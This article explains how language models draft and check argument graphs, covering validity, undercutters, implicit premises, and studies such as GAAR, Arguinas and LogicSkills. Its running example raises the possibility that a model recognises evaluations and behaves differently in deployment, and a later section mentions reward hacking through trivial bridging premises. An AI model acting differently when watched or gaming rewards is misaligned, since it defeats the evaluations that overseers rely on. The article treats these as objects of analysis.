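# Using Language Models to Build and Check Argument Graphs

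## What is an argument graph, and what does checking one involve?

An argument graph sets out an argument as separate claims, with links that show which claims support or attack which others. This lets a reader accept one part of the argument and dispute another. That is harder in prose, which tends to run claims and inferences together and can read smoothly even when a claim is missing. Teachers of critical thinking use these graphs, which they call argument maps, and computer scientists use them to study reasoning from incomplete or conflicting information.

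Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft an argument graph from a page of text and criticise an existing one. How far to rely on the result depends on what needs checking, because "checking an argument" covers at least seven different jobs. Ordinary software does some of them exactly, but nobody has an exact method for the rest.

### The parts of a graph

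The nodes of the graph are claims, meaning sentences that could be true or false. Questions and orders can't be nodes, and neither can a sentence that contains an inference. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder's *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* discusses the remark that the poor outrank the rich in a democracy because there are more of them. This remark needs two nodes, since "because" marks an inference from one claim to another.

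An inference step goes from one or more claims, called premises, to another claim, called the conclusion. The conclusion of one step can be a premise of the next, so steps can be chained into long arguments. A support link runs from premises to the conclusion they are reasons for. An attack link runs from a claim to whatever that claim gives reason to doubt.

Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation frameworks, which date from 1995, are also graphs, but each node is a whole argument and the links represent only attack or defeat, as Modgil and Prakken explain in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (2013). From here on, a node is always a single claim.

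The running example is a short argument that a developer might give before releasing a language model, and it has all of these parts. The evaluation is a fixed set of test requests, some of them harmful. Deployment means use by real customers.

- P1: Every model that passed the evaluation refused the harmful requests in it.
- P2: This model passed the evaluation.
- C1: This model refused the harmful requests in the evaluation.
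- C2: This model will refuse harmful requests in deployment.
- U: This model can tell when someone is evaluating it.

P1 and P2 support C1, and C1 supports C2. U is an objection, and its arrow points at the step between C1 and C2.

```
P1 --+
     +--> C1 ------> C2
P2 --+           ^
                 |
                 U  (attack)
```

### Valid, sound and defeasible steps

An inference step is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. The step from P1 and P2 to C1 is valid. Suppose C1 is false, so the model did not refuse. If P2 is true, the model passed without refusing, which makes P1 false.

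A valid step can have false premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls a step sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If the pass mark was 95 percent and some model passed after answering a few harmful requests, P1 is false, so the step to C1 is valid but not sound. Valid steps are also monotonic, which means that adding a premise cannot make them invalid. Adding U to P1 and P2 therefore leaves C1 as well supported as before.

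The step from C1 to C2, however, is invalid. A model could recognise the test, refuse every harmful request in it, and later help a customer with a harmful request. C1 would then be true and C2 false. Logicians call such a situation a countermodel, and a single one proves a step invalid, even if it is unlikely to occur.

Still, C1 is some reason to believe C2. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour later, just as seeing many white swans is evidence that all swans are white. Steps like this are defeasible, meaning that they give good reason for their conclusion but new information can overturn it. According to Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a defeasible step is distinguished by the fact that a person may have to take back the conclusion without taking back any premise. A traveller who sees a black swan in Australia gives up "all swans are white" but still believes, correctly,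 that the earlier swans were white. Almost any evidence for C2 would support it only defeasibly, because C2 is a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that anyone who makes a prediction must presume that no unknown factor will interfere.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), called the rule that makes a piece of evidence relevant to a claim a "warrant". It is often unstated. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city debating protected bike lanes. The evidence may be that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries, and the warrant is that safer infrastructure lowers the risk of a crash.

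### Three places to attack

An objection can attack a premise, a conclusion or the inference between them, a division that Prakken (2025) sets out for the whole field in *Computational Argumentation*. An audit that found a clerical error in the test records would attack P2, and a log of the deployed model answering a harmful request would attack C2. U attacks the inference from C1 to C2, because if the model knew it was in a test, its conduct there is poor evidence of its conduct elsewhere. U is compatible with every premise, and it gives no reason to think C2 false, since a model that can spot a test may well refuse harmful requests everywhere.

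An attack on the step itself is an undercutter. The term goes back to Pollock, who gives the example of an ornithologist, Herbert, who reports that not all swans are white. Simon, a reliable friend, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes the reason for believing Herbert's report without casting doubt on whether he made it. The remark is not evidence that all swans are white, because an incompetent man can be right by accident.

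Undercutters can attack only defeasible steps. The step to C1 can't be undercut, because anyone who rejects C1 must also reject P1 or P2. The second step can be made valid too by adding its warrant as a premise, "if this model refused in the evaluation, it will refuse in deployment". U then attacks that premise instead of the step. Modgil and Prakken resist treating all attacks on inferences this way, partly because others have argued that the deductive versions can give counterintuitive results, and partly because people do in fact draw tentative conclusions that their premises don't guarantee, and argue about those inferences. Either version of the graph is workable, but C2 is equally doubtful in both, and making every step valid may only move the weak points into the premises.

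### Joint premises and independent reasons

P1 and P2 are joint premises, meaning that neither supports C1 without the other. If outside testers had also tried for a month to get harmful answers from the model and failed, their result would be an independent reason for C2. It could still support C2 even if U had defeated the first reason. A graph has to distinguish joint premises from independent reasons because the difference determines how much of the argument loses support when a premise fails.

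The usual test for whether premises support a conclusion separately or together is to delete one and see whether the rest still support it. Davies and colleagues apply it to a family choosing a holiday. "Rome is beautiful" is a reason for going to Rome on its own. "We could visit your relatives there" and "we really need to visit them" work together, though only the first has any force alone.

Cases like that make the test less clear-cut than it looks. Rast (2018), in *Towards a Model of Argument Strength for Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, treats the test as a rule of thumb. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, call the problem unsolved in their subtitle. "Linked" and "convergent" are the technical terms for joint and independent. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) goes further and allows that there may be no fact about whether some arguments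 are linked or convergent. So two careful people can draw different graphs of the same paragraph without either making a mistake.

### Seven checks

A graph can pass one check and fail another, since a step can be valid even when P1 is false. The table gives each check as a question about the example.

| Check | Question for the example | Exact procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed structure | Do all the links join permitted kinds of node, with no claim supporting itself? | Yes |
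| Which claims survive attack | Does C2 still stand once U is in the graph? | Yes, after someone chooses the rule for survival |
| Validity of each step | Could P1 and P2 be true and C1 false? | Yes for many logics, after translation into formulas |
| Faithfulness to the source text | Does P1 match what the developer meant? | No |
| Truth of the premises | Did this model really pass? | No general one |
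| Strength of defeasible steps | How much support does C1 give to C2? | No agreed one |
| Objections left out | What could go wrong besides U? | No |

The structure of an argument graph is the easy part to check. Vink and colleagues give every node in their system a type and list the pairs of types that each kind of link may join. Backing, for instance, may support a warrant but not a claim. A validator, which is ordinary software that applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer for the same graph, can enforce such a list without interpreting the text. Rast also requires graphs to be finite, connected and free of cycles. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) ban cycles because a premise that rests on its own conclusion gives that conclusion no independent justification. Dung's frameworks do allow cycles, since two arguments can attack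 each other. These structural checks do not cover content, so a well-formed graph of gibberish would pass. Davies and colleagues warn that mapping software does not check what students type into the boxes.

Software can also compute which claims survive attack, given formal rules for when an attack succeeds and when a counterattack cancels it. In the example, nothing attacks U, so the step from C1 fails and C2 loses its support, but C1 is unaffected. This computation can take a long time on large graphs with many mutual attacks. *Computing Repairs Under Functional and Inclusion Dependencies via Argumentation* (2023) notes that under one standard rule, preferred semantics, deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one acceptable set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

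Validity can be checked exactly only after formalisation, the translation of sentences into formulas. Applied to this one model, P1 becomes "if it passed, it refused". The model either passed or didn't, and either refused or didn't, which gives four combinations. Both premises hold in only one of them, and in that one the model refused, so the step is valid. The same method, listing every combination in a table, can check the validity of any argument built from whole sentences with "and", "or", "not" and "if", although the number of rows doubles with each new sentence. First-order logic adds "every" and "some", and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide validity for all of it. Many useful fragments are still decidable, including the one with only simple properties such as "passed" and "refused", which is all that P1 needs.

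A verdict of "invalid" needs more care than a verdict of "valid". The philosopher Gerald Massey argued in 1981 (in a passage discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that we can show an argument is valid by finding a valid form that it fits, but that failing to find one proves nothing, because a better translation or a richer logic might still succeed. The countermodel to the second step partly avoids this problem. It describes a situation in plain words, and anyone who agrees that C1 is true and C2 false in that situation can see that the step is invalid without using a formula. A defender of the argument can still reply that the developer was taking the bridging premise for granted.

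Whether that reply is fair is a question of faithfulness, which exact methods can't settle. Software can compare one formula with another, but it has no formula for what the author meant. Suppose the developer wrote that "models that passed refused harmful requests". P1 turns this into a claim about every such model and, on a natural reading, every harmful request in the test. That is more precise than the original and perhaps stronger than the developer would defend. Sometimes it is unclear whether a text contains an argument at all. Davies and colleagues discuss the slogan of a money-lender called Hindmarsh, which told people that if they were after a new car, "now is the time" and Hindmarsh the place to go. The slogan is literally a conditional statement, but as advertising it is an argument for borrowing from Hindmarsh, even though neither that conclusion nor the premise that people want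 a new car appears as a claim in the text.

Whether a premise is true depends on facts outside the graph, so the way to check it varies from premise to premise. Someone with the test records could check P2 quickly. Checking P1 requires the records of every model that passed, and someone has to judge whether the graders identified refusals correctly. Each answer rests on further claims, and the checking has to stop at some point. Davies and colleagues remark that a housemate's word is good enough evidence of whether there is milk in the fridge. People have to decide what evidence is good enough for releasing a language model, because no algorithm supplies that standard.

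The strength of defeasible steps is hard to check because there are too many procedures for calculating it. If two independent reasons for C2 each have a strength of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, one rule that Rast considers counts only the stronger reason, which gives 0.6. Robert Yanal's formula, x + y − xy, gives 0.84, and Marcin Selinger's variant, 2x + 2y − 2xy − 1, gives 0.68. The arithmetic is exact in all three, but the initial 0.6 was an intuitive guess, and Rast concludes that no single solution is justified outside a particular theory of knowledge. Prakken adds that "strength" has several meanings. A short argument gives an opponent fewer points to attack, but a longer one may persuade better because the audience already accepts its intermediate steps. *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength* treats strength as resistance to attack and shows that most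 of the principles in the literature fail for it.

Missing objections are the hardest to check for, because the other checks all work on material that someone has already supplied. If U is deleted from the example, the graph is still well formed, C2 survives, and the first step is still valid. Listing more exceptions would not permanently solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws of nature that hold only when other things are equal have exceptions that nobody has met yet and that people may not even be able to imagine. For C2, these might include customers who write in a language the evaluation never used, or who split a harmful request into ten innocent ones.

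## Can a model draft the graph and supply the missing premises?

A language model can turn a short, clearly written argument into a reasonable graph, and it can nearly always propose a premise that makes a weak step valid. Establishing that the proposed premise is the right one is much harder, because many premises would make the same step valid and the text states none of them.

### From text to graph

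Argument mining is the extraction of arguments from text. Pirozelli and colleagues split the job into stages, each with its own prompt, because models tend to lose track of the overall structure when they do everything in one pass. The model lists the claims in the text, merges those that repeat each other, and rewrites the rest so that each makes sense alone. It then picks the main conclusion and looks for claims that support or attack it. The system repeats this search for every claim it finds, so the graph grows downwards from the conclusion. Further prompts separate joint premises from independent reasons, identify undercutters, and add implicit premises, which the argument needs but its author left unstated.

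The system did well on 42 short arguments from a textbook by Marcus Sacrini, who had diagrammed each one. It found the right main conclusion in 92.5 percent of them, and two annotators gave its implicit premises an average of 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3. In one argument, a teacher will have to pass every student because students who fail drop out and the college board does not want to lose their fees. The model added two premises, that such a board will take measures to prevent failures and that the teacher has to follow the board's directives. The argument needs something like both, and the second is an obvious one for a critic to challenge first.

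Its scores were much worse on two standard benchmarks, one of student essays and one of abstracts from medical trials. The measure was F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it found, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the essays, the system scored 33 for finding the claims and 0.4 for linking them. These scores are low partly because a claim counted as found only if the system marked exactly the same words as the annotators, and small differences in the marked words hardly matter to someone reading the graph. But when Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the annotators' own claims, the score for links rose to 51.5 on the medical abstracts and only to 22.9 on the essays, which are much longer. An older system by Morio and colleagues (2022) had scored 55.7 for links on the essays while also finding the claims itself. The method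 is therefore weak on long texts, and strict scoring does not fully account for this.

The graphs also varied considerably between runs. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent. Comparing them can also show which links to check, since a link that appears in only one of five graphs probably needs a closer look.

### How GAAR reconstructs an argument

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine called GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction) that checks and repairs its own drafts. It outputs a list of premises and a conclusion. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, does the reading and writing. A solver, a program that decides exactly whether given formulas can all be true together, checks the logic.

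The worked example is a short debating argument that we should allow abortion. Its premises are that we allow contraception, that abortion is in effect no different because it too prevents a potential human being from developing, and that the morning-after pill is an even closer case.

1. **Fallacy detection.** The model looks for fallacies first, because they affect what a faithful reconstruction looks like. An argument with a formal fallacy, such as "if it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing", ought to stay invalid. Here the model reports an informal fallacy, false equivalence.
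2. **First reconstruction.** The model writes six premises and a conclusion. Two of the premises are implicit: that preventing the development of a potential human being is the morally relevant property, and that if two practices share it and we allow one, we should allow the other.
3. **Formalisation.** The model translates each sentence into a formula of first-order logic and writes a key to the symbols.
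4. **Solver check.** The solver tests whether the premises and the denial of the conclusion can all be true together. They cannot, so the argument is valid. An invalid draft would go back to step 2.
5. **Pruning.** The solver looks for the smallest sets of premises that prove the conclusion, and removes any premise that appears in none of them. The premise about the morning-after pill goes.
6. **Back-translation.** The model turns the formulas back into English with the help of the key. This brings out what the formulas really say, and the premise about the relevant property now begins "for anything x".
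7. **Faithfulness judging.** A model prompted as a judge compares the result with the original text. It asks whether the premises are accurate, whether any essential ones are missing, and whether any are unnecessary. The draft fails on accuracy. Its general premises would also cover celibacy, which the author did not have in mind, and its conclusion says that we allow abortion when the author meant that we should.
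8. **Repair.** The judge's comments go back to step 2. The second draft replaces the general rules with conditionals about contraception and abortion alone, and it passes both the solver and the judge. If an argument keeps failing, the engine can also revise its verdict about fallacies.

The result is cleaner than the original, but it leaves out the morning-after pill, which the author thought was the closest analogy and a defender of the argument might think the best part. The analogy was dropped because the proof did not need it, and the judge still marked the reconstruction complete. The repair also made the argument harder to test. The general rule could be tested on cases outside the debate. Forced sterilisation, for example, also prevents the development of potential human beings, so the rule implies that we should allow it, which is a serious objection to the rule. The repaired premises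 mention only two practices, so this objection does not apply to them, and a critic now has to argue about abortion directly.

### Why every reconstruction came out valid

Ryu and colleagues found that, with prompting alone, the best model they tested, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, produced valid argument reconstructions 80.8 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, did so 59.2 percent of the time. GAAR, using the same Sonnet 4.5, reached 100 percent. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2.

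The model was no better at logic in the second case. The engine rejects drafts until one is valid, so the loop should reach 100 percent if it works as designed. The prompts also make a valid draft easier to reach. The solver prompt includes an instruction to add any missing premises that the proof needs, and the judge prompt includes one to keep premises that bridge a logical gap. Arguments with formal fallacies skip the validity check.

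Validity was also a poor indicator of faithfulness to the text. When Ryu and colleagues removed the faithfulness judging from the engine, they still got 100 percent validity. But Sonnet 4.5, again the judge, preferred these reconstructions to the full engine's in only 25.3 percent of comparisons without a tie. It preferred those from GPT-5.2, which had lower validity, in 48.8 percent. A human expert agreed with 89.2 percent of a sample of 120 of the judge's decisions.

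Training can widen the gap between validity and faithfulness. Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and language models to make a dataset called Arguinas. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on it. The trained model's reconstructions were valid 95.0 percent of the time, compared with 25.8 percent for the ordinary version. Yet the judge found the ordinary version more faithful in 64.0 percent of the comparisons it decided. Small models trained on Arguinas first also did better at several other tasks, such as judging legal arguments.

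An average reconstruction in Arguinas has about eight premises. GPT-5.2 classed 41 percent of premises as implicit, so about three of the eight came from the engine rather than the text. This proportion partly reflects the method, since the engine has to add a premise wherever a step would otherwise be invalid. A looser standard would probably have produced fewer additions.

GAAR's predecessor, AAR, scored 100 percent for validity but often misrepresented the original arguments. It was built to reconstruct points from peer reviews at AI conferences, where deductive arguments are common. On more general material, it recast 80.6 percent of inductive arguments, which move from particular observations to a wider claim, as deductive ones. It misrepresented premises in 44.2 percent of its reconstructions, often by making them too general. One such change would turn "this medicine reduces cold symptoms"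 into a claim about all medicines. Essential premises were missing from 20.0 percent of reconstructions, and 48.3 percent contained superfluous ones, such as rhetoric or paraphrases. GPT-5.2 counted these errors, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

### A bridging premise makes any argument valid

GAAR handles non-deductive arguments by adding a bridging premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". An example is the warrant that made the developer's second step valid in the previous section, labelled B here: if this model refused the harmful requests in the evaluation (C1), it will refuse harmful requests in deployment (C2).

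No countermodel exists, because it would have to make C1 and B true and C2 false, and B is false whenever C1 is true and C2 is false. This holds whatever C1 and C2 are. Suppose the developer had argued that the model will refuse harmful requests because the evaluation took place on a Tuesday. Adding the premise "if the evaluation took place on a Tuesday, this model will refuse harmful requests in deployment" makes that argument valid too, so a solver would pass both arguments.

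This is a well-known objection to rebuilding everyday arguments as deductive ones. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, credit it to the philosophers Govier and Hitchcock. They still require their reconstructions to be valid, but only as a check that no part of the inference is left unstated. They point out that a valid reconstruction may still misread the text.

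Asking for the weakest premise that closes the gap doesn't help, because the answer is B, the original step rewritten as the conditional "if C1, then C2." Suppose some premise Q, together with C1, guarantees C2. Then B is true whenever Q is, so Q implies B. The same goes for every other premise that closes the gap, which makes B the weakest.

Bridging premises also make it harder to tell a fallacy from an ordinary inference. One argument in Arguinas has two premises, that cultures would disagree widely about morality if there were no moral absolutes, and that they do disagree. It concludes that there are no moral absolutes. GPT-5.2 had planted a formal fallacy in this text, and GAAR correctly left the argument invalid. But someone could also read it as an inference to the best explanation, with the absence of moral absolutes explaining the disagreement. GAAR has a template for such inferences,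 which adds a bridging premise and makes them valid. The same text can therefore come out valid or invalid, depending on how the model classifies the inference before the solver runs.

The problem also matters for training. In *Argunauts Training Phase III*, Betz (2025) trained a small model with automatic rewards for, among other things, valid inferences and the absence of irrelevant premises. Betz warned that such rewards raise the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task well. A model would earn both rewards by adding a bridging premise, which makes the inference valid and counts as relevant because the proof uses it.

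### What makes a premise a good one

An implicit premise should be weak enough to believe and strong enough to close the gap. The author should be willing to accept it. It should also be open to attack, meaning that a critic can test it without having to argue about the original step all over again. B fails the last of these tests. Two other premises could do its work in the developer's argument:

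- P3: In deployment, this model will respond to each kind of request as it did in the evaluation.
- P4: The evaluation included every kind of harmful request that customers will make.

Together with C1, P3 and P4 make the step valid. Any harmful request from a customer is of a kind that the evaluation included (P4), the model refused requests of that kind (C1), and it will respond the same way again (P3). The table compares this pair with B and two other candidates.

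| Candidate | Closes the gap? | Believable? | Would the developer accept it? | What can a critic test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | As much as the original step | Yes | Only the original step |
| Every model that refuses in an evaluation refuses in deployment | Yes | No | Probably not | Whether any model is an exception |
| Most models behave in deployment as they did in evaluation | No, the step stays defeasible | Perhaps | Probably | The record of other models |
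| P3 and P4 | Yes | P3 perhaps, P4 hardly | P3 probably, P4 in a weaker form | Whether the model can spot a test; which requests the evaluation left out |

P3 and P4 are the most useful candidates because they separate two worries that B combines. The objection U, that the model can tell when someone is evaluating it, applies to P3. A customer who writes in a language that the evaluation never used is a problem for P4. P4 is almost certainly false, since no evaluation covers everything. The developer could weaken it to "almost every kind", but would then have to weaken the conclusion too, to "the model will refuse almost every kind of harmful request". When nobody can find a premise that is both believable and strong enough to support the conclusion, the conclusion is probably too strong.

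A solver can run only one of the four tests, the one that checks whether the premise closes the gap. Without a solver, models can fail even that test. In a chat that Betz reproduces, the trained model reconstructed a text arguing that school uniforms deter crime. Its premises were about a survey of teachers, bullying and a sense of belonging. When asked for a connecting premise, the model added that a positive school environment contributes to a safer one, which still doesn't connect teachers' opinions to a fall in crime. The reconstruction also left out the text's most direct evidence, a drop in reported assaults and robberies after a school district in Long Beach introduced uniforms.

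The test of belief and the test of what the author would accept can also conflict. Pastor and Oostdijk discuss a person who does not want the COVID vaccine "because one day I want to have babies". They supply the premise that vaccines cause infertility, which is false but very likely what the writer meant. A charitable model might supply a more believable premise and so misreport the argument. The opposite mistake is to attribute to an author a worse premise than the argument needed, which is a straw man. Speakers often leave a premise out because it is weak, so neither mistake is easy to rule out from the text.

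Betz and Richardson (2021), who built *DeepA2*, an early system for reconstructing arguments with a language model, describe this as a trade-off between producing a good argument and accounting for the text. In one of their examples, about experiments on animals, the reconstruction replaces the original claim, that there is no reason to perform the experiment if the animal is not like us, with the stronger claim that performing it is wrong in that case. The change makes the argument fit a standard valid form. Betz and Richardson accept that a text can have several equally legitimate reconstructions. They also admit that their system, which works from short isolated passages, cannot check whether an added premise is plausible or fits the author's other convictions. Whoever commissions a graph should therefore decide beforehand whether it should record what the author meant or make the best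 case for the conclusion.

Pastor and Oostdijk narrow the choice by requiring each reconstruction to follow a recognised argumentation scheme, a common pattern of everyday reasoning catalogued by the philosopher Douglas Walton and others. In one tweet, the writer concludes that nobody had proven a vaccine's effect on infection, because Birx says so. The matching scheme, argument from position to know, requires the premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines, which a critic can check. However, giving a model the catalogue doesn't guarantee better premises. Ryu and colleagues tried GAAR with 60 of Walton's schemes and with only four broad types of argument, and the version with 60 schemes won 46.5 percent of the decided contests.

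### Do the added premises help?

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, took 420 pairs of claims from a collection of short argumentative texts. The first claim supports the second in a third of the pairs, attacks it in another third, and is unrelated to it in the rest. A program translated the claims into logic, treated phrases with similar meanings as the same, and used a solver to classify each pair. Its accuracy was 0.426, compared with about 0.333 for guessing. Feng and Hunter then had the language model DeepSeek v3.2 write premises to connect the claims. One added premise raised accuracy to 0.512 (with slightly different settings), and a chain of four raised it to 0.555.

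The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt told DeepSeek the correct relation. A model told that one claim supports another will write premises that lead from the first to the second. The program then partly recovered a label that the prompt had supplied, and it still misclassified almost half of the pairs. DeepSeek wrote no premises for unrelated pairs, so the experiment leaves out the case that should worry a user most, in which a model invents a plausible connection between unrelated claims. The experiment also counts undercutters as contradictions, although an undercutter and the conclusion of the step it attacks can both be true.

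The experiment also did not test whether the premises were what the writers had in mind. One text says that landfills produce a lot of odour and are bad for handling our trash. DeepSeek's single premise was that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is reasonable. Its longer chain said that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health. The writer may have meant only that landfills smell bad. A longer chain gives the program more material to match, but it also attributes more claims to the writer.

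An earlier experiment by the same researchers gives another reason for caution. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) used two datasets of enthymemes (arguments with an unstated part) that already include a correct missing premise for each argument. With the correct premises, the program recognised that the conclusion followed in 29.2 percent of the cases from one dataset and 52.0 percent from the other. With three-step chains written by DeepSeek, the figures were 56.0 and 71.6 percent. Since the model's premises scored far higher than the correct ones, the score must measure something other than correctness. The chains probably scored higher because they share more of the conclusion's wording, as the prompt asked for steps from the premise to the claim.

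### People disagree about what is missing

Human answers are an imperfect test of a model's premises because people disagree about what an argument leaves unstated. Pastor and Oostdijk had five trained annotators look for unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, with at least three annotators per tweet. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.516 for whether a tweet contained an argument with an unstated part, and 0.453 when the annotators also had to say whether that part was a premise or a conclusion.

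Those figures cover only the labels, and people who agree that a premise is missing can still supply different ones. In one tweet, a user expressed outrage that somebody had used false data to recommend a COVID vaccine for children, and complained of "SOCIALIST control". One annotator supplied the premise that using false data this way is an outrage that calls for action. Another supplied the premise that the authorities were pursuing control instead of public health. A third thought nothing was missing. The first two premises support different arguments, so an objection to one might not affect the other.

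Some of the disagreement was error. The annotators reported that their work got noticeably worse after about two hours, and agreement varied a great deal depending on who was on the team. But Pastor and Oostdijk argue that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in how people read, and that majority votes discard this information. In a later paper, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), they found that every model they trained to detect arguments with unstated premises levelled off at an F1 of around 0.67 (out of 1), whatever data or features they added. They propose scoring models against the full spread of votes. A graph tool could likewise show two candidate premises where readers are likely to disagree, instead of showing only one.

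### How much of a low score is format?

A model's score can also depend more on the format of its answer than on how well it understands the argument. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from three encyclopedia articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave twelve models either the premises or the conclusion of each argument, usually with the source passage, and asked for the rest. F1 scores were low, between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1.

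One model's reasoning suggested that much of this had little to do with moral reasoning. Models listed several conclusions when the answer key had one. They also split a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves, and the grader gave neither half any credit. So Kierans and colleagues changed the instructions and tested five newer models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give raised its score for recovering premises from 0.510 to 0.662. All five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the best instructions for each, but those were chosen after the tests. In a fairer comparison, where every model got the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

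Giving the model the number of premises reveals how finely the answer key divides the argument, which someone with an unfamiliar text would not know. The models' training data may also have included these arguments. When Kierans and colleagues removed the source passage and left only the premises, the models recovered the conclusions about as well as before, and sometimes better. They would not have that advantage with an original argument in a new report.

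The benchmark is also a small first attempt. One model generated the answer key, one annotator reviewed it, and the grading model's scores agreed only moderately with a human grader's. Kierans and colleagues have not yet put the questions to human experts, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators disagreed often enough that a good score may be well below 1.

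## Can a model tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises?

Language models now judge most short inference steps correctly, although many do worse when people already believe or reject the conclusion. A verdict of "valid" or "invalid" alone gives the reader nothing to check. If a step is invalid, though, a model can supply a countermodel, which a reader or a short program can confirm without trusting the model.

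### Right verdicts without reasons

Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, tested ten models on three skills that logic courses teach.

- **Symbolisation.** The model translates a sentence into a formula. "All raths are uffish" becomes "for anything x, if x is a rath, then x is uffish".
- **Countermodel construction.** The model receives an invalid argument, already in formulas, and describes a world of three objects in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
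- **Validity assessment.** The model reads several premises in words and picks which of six candidate conclusions must follow.

Rabern and colleagues used both English and Lewis Carroll's nonsense words, such as "raths", in the two tasks that use sentences, to see whether knowledge of the world helped or hurt performance.

GPT-4o scored 86.3 percent on validity but only 10.0 percent on countermodels. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2 and 13.3 percent. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 98.8 and 98.7 percent.

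The low scores are surprising because a step is invalid exactly when it has a countermodel. A model that rejects five wrong conclusions for the right reason should have some idea of how each could be false. GPT-4o evidently reached many right verdicts without being able to show why. Part of the gap comes from the tests, since the validity task lets a model compare six options in words, while the countermodel task requires it to assign a value to every symbol. But bad formatting explains only about a quarter of the failed countermodels. The other 72.9 percent were well formed but didn't work, usually because they made a premise false.

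Rabern and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 100,000 examples of symbolisation and 100,000 of countermodels. Its symbolisation score rose from 8.3 to 95.7 percent and its countermodel score from 0 to about 23 percent. Its validity judgements did not improve. Of its usable answers, 37.7 percent were right before the training and 35.0 percent after.

Newer models have the same gap in harder material. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models whether two short programs always behave alike. The models gave the right verdict 90.6 percent of the time, but only 56.4 percent of their first attempts at a proof passed an automatic check. The verdict score may overstate their ability, since all 200 pairs of programs were equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent"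 would have had a perfect score. Many of the proofs failed because the software could not parse them, so the proof score is somewhat too low. Once Opus 5.5 could see the error messages, its success rate on the proofs rose from 54.5 to 97.5 percent.

The results on single claims are more useful for checking an argument graph. Wang and colleagues showed the models one claim at a time from these proofs and compared the models' verdicts with a solver's. The models agreed with the solver 98.8 percent of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol agreed 99.98 percent of the time. However, high agreement was easy to reach because most of the claims were true. The models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, or 6.6 percent.

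Showing a model one step at a time seems to help it spot faulty steps. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models often write a proof with a faulty step, then reject that step when they see it alone. An argument graph already separates the steps, so it suits this kind of checking.

### Belief bias

People tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and to reject a valid one when they don't. Psychologists have studied this effect, called belief bias, since the early 1980s. For example, "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine but is invalid. The mistake is obvious in an argument of the same form: "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects."

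*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models for the same effect. It used 160 syllogisms, mostly arguments with two premises about categories, like the one about roses. On average, the models scored 10.8 points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.3 percent when they agreed and 53.6 percent when they conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 and 98.6 percent.

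These gaps don't cleanly measure belief bias. Half the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. A valid argument about blargs therefore counted as a conflict between logic and belief, though nobody has beliefs about blargs. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 items in the "agree" group were invalid, and that 58 of the 78 in the "conflict" group were valid. A model with no belief bias that always answered "invalid" would score 78 percent on the "agree" group and 26 percent on the "conflict" group.

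Llama 3.3 70B rejected too many arguments, recognising only 46.7 percent of the valid syllogisms. Given its overall error rates, it would have scored about 81 percent where belief and validity agree and 58 percent where they conflict, even if belief had no effect. That accounts for roughly 23 points of its 32-point gap and leaves about nine for belief. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments. Its error rates alone predict a score about 25 points higher on the "conflict" group, but the actual difference was only 13.7 points. It therefore probably has a belief bias of about the same size as Llama's, hidden by its tendency to answer "valid".

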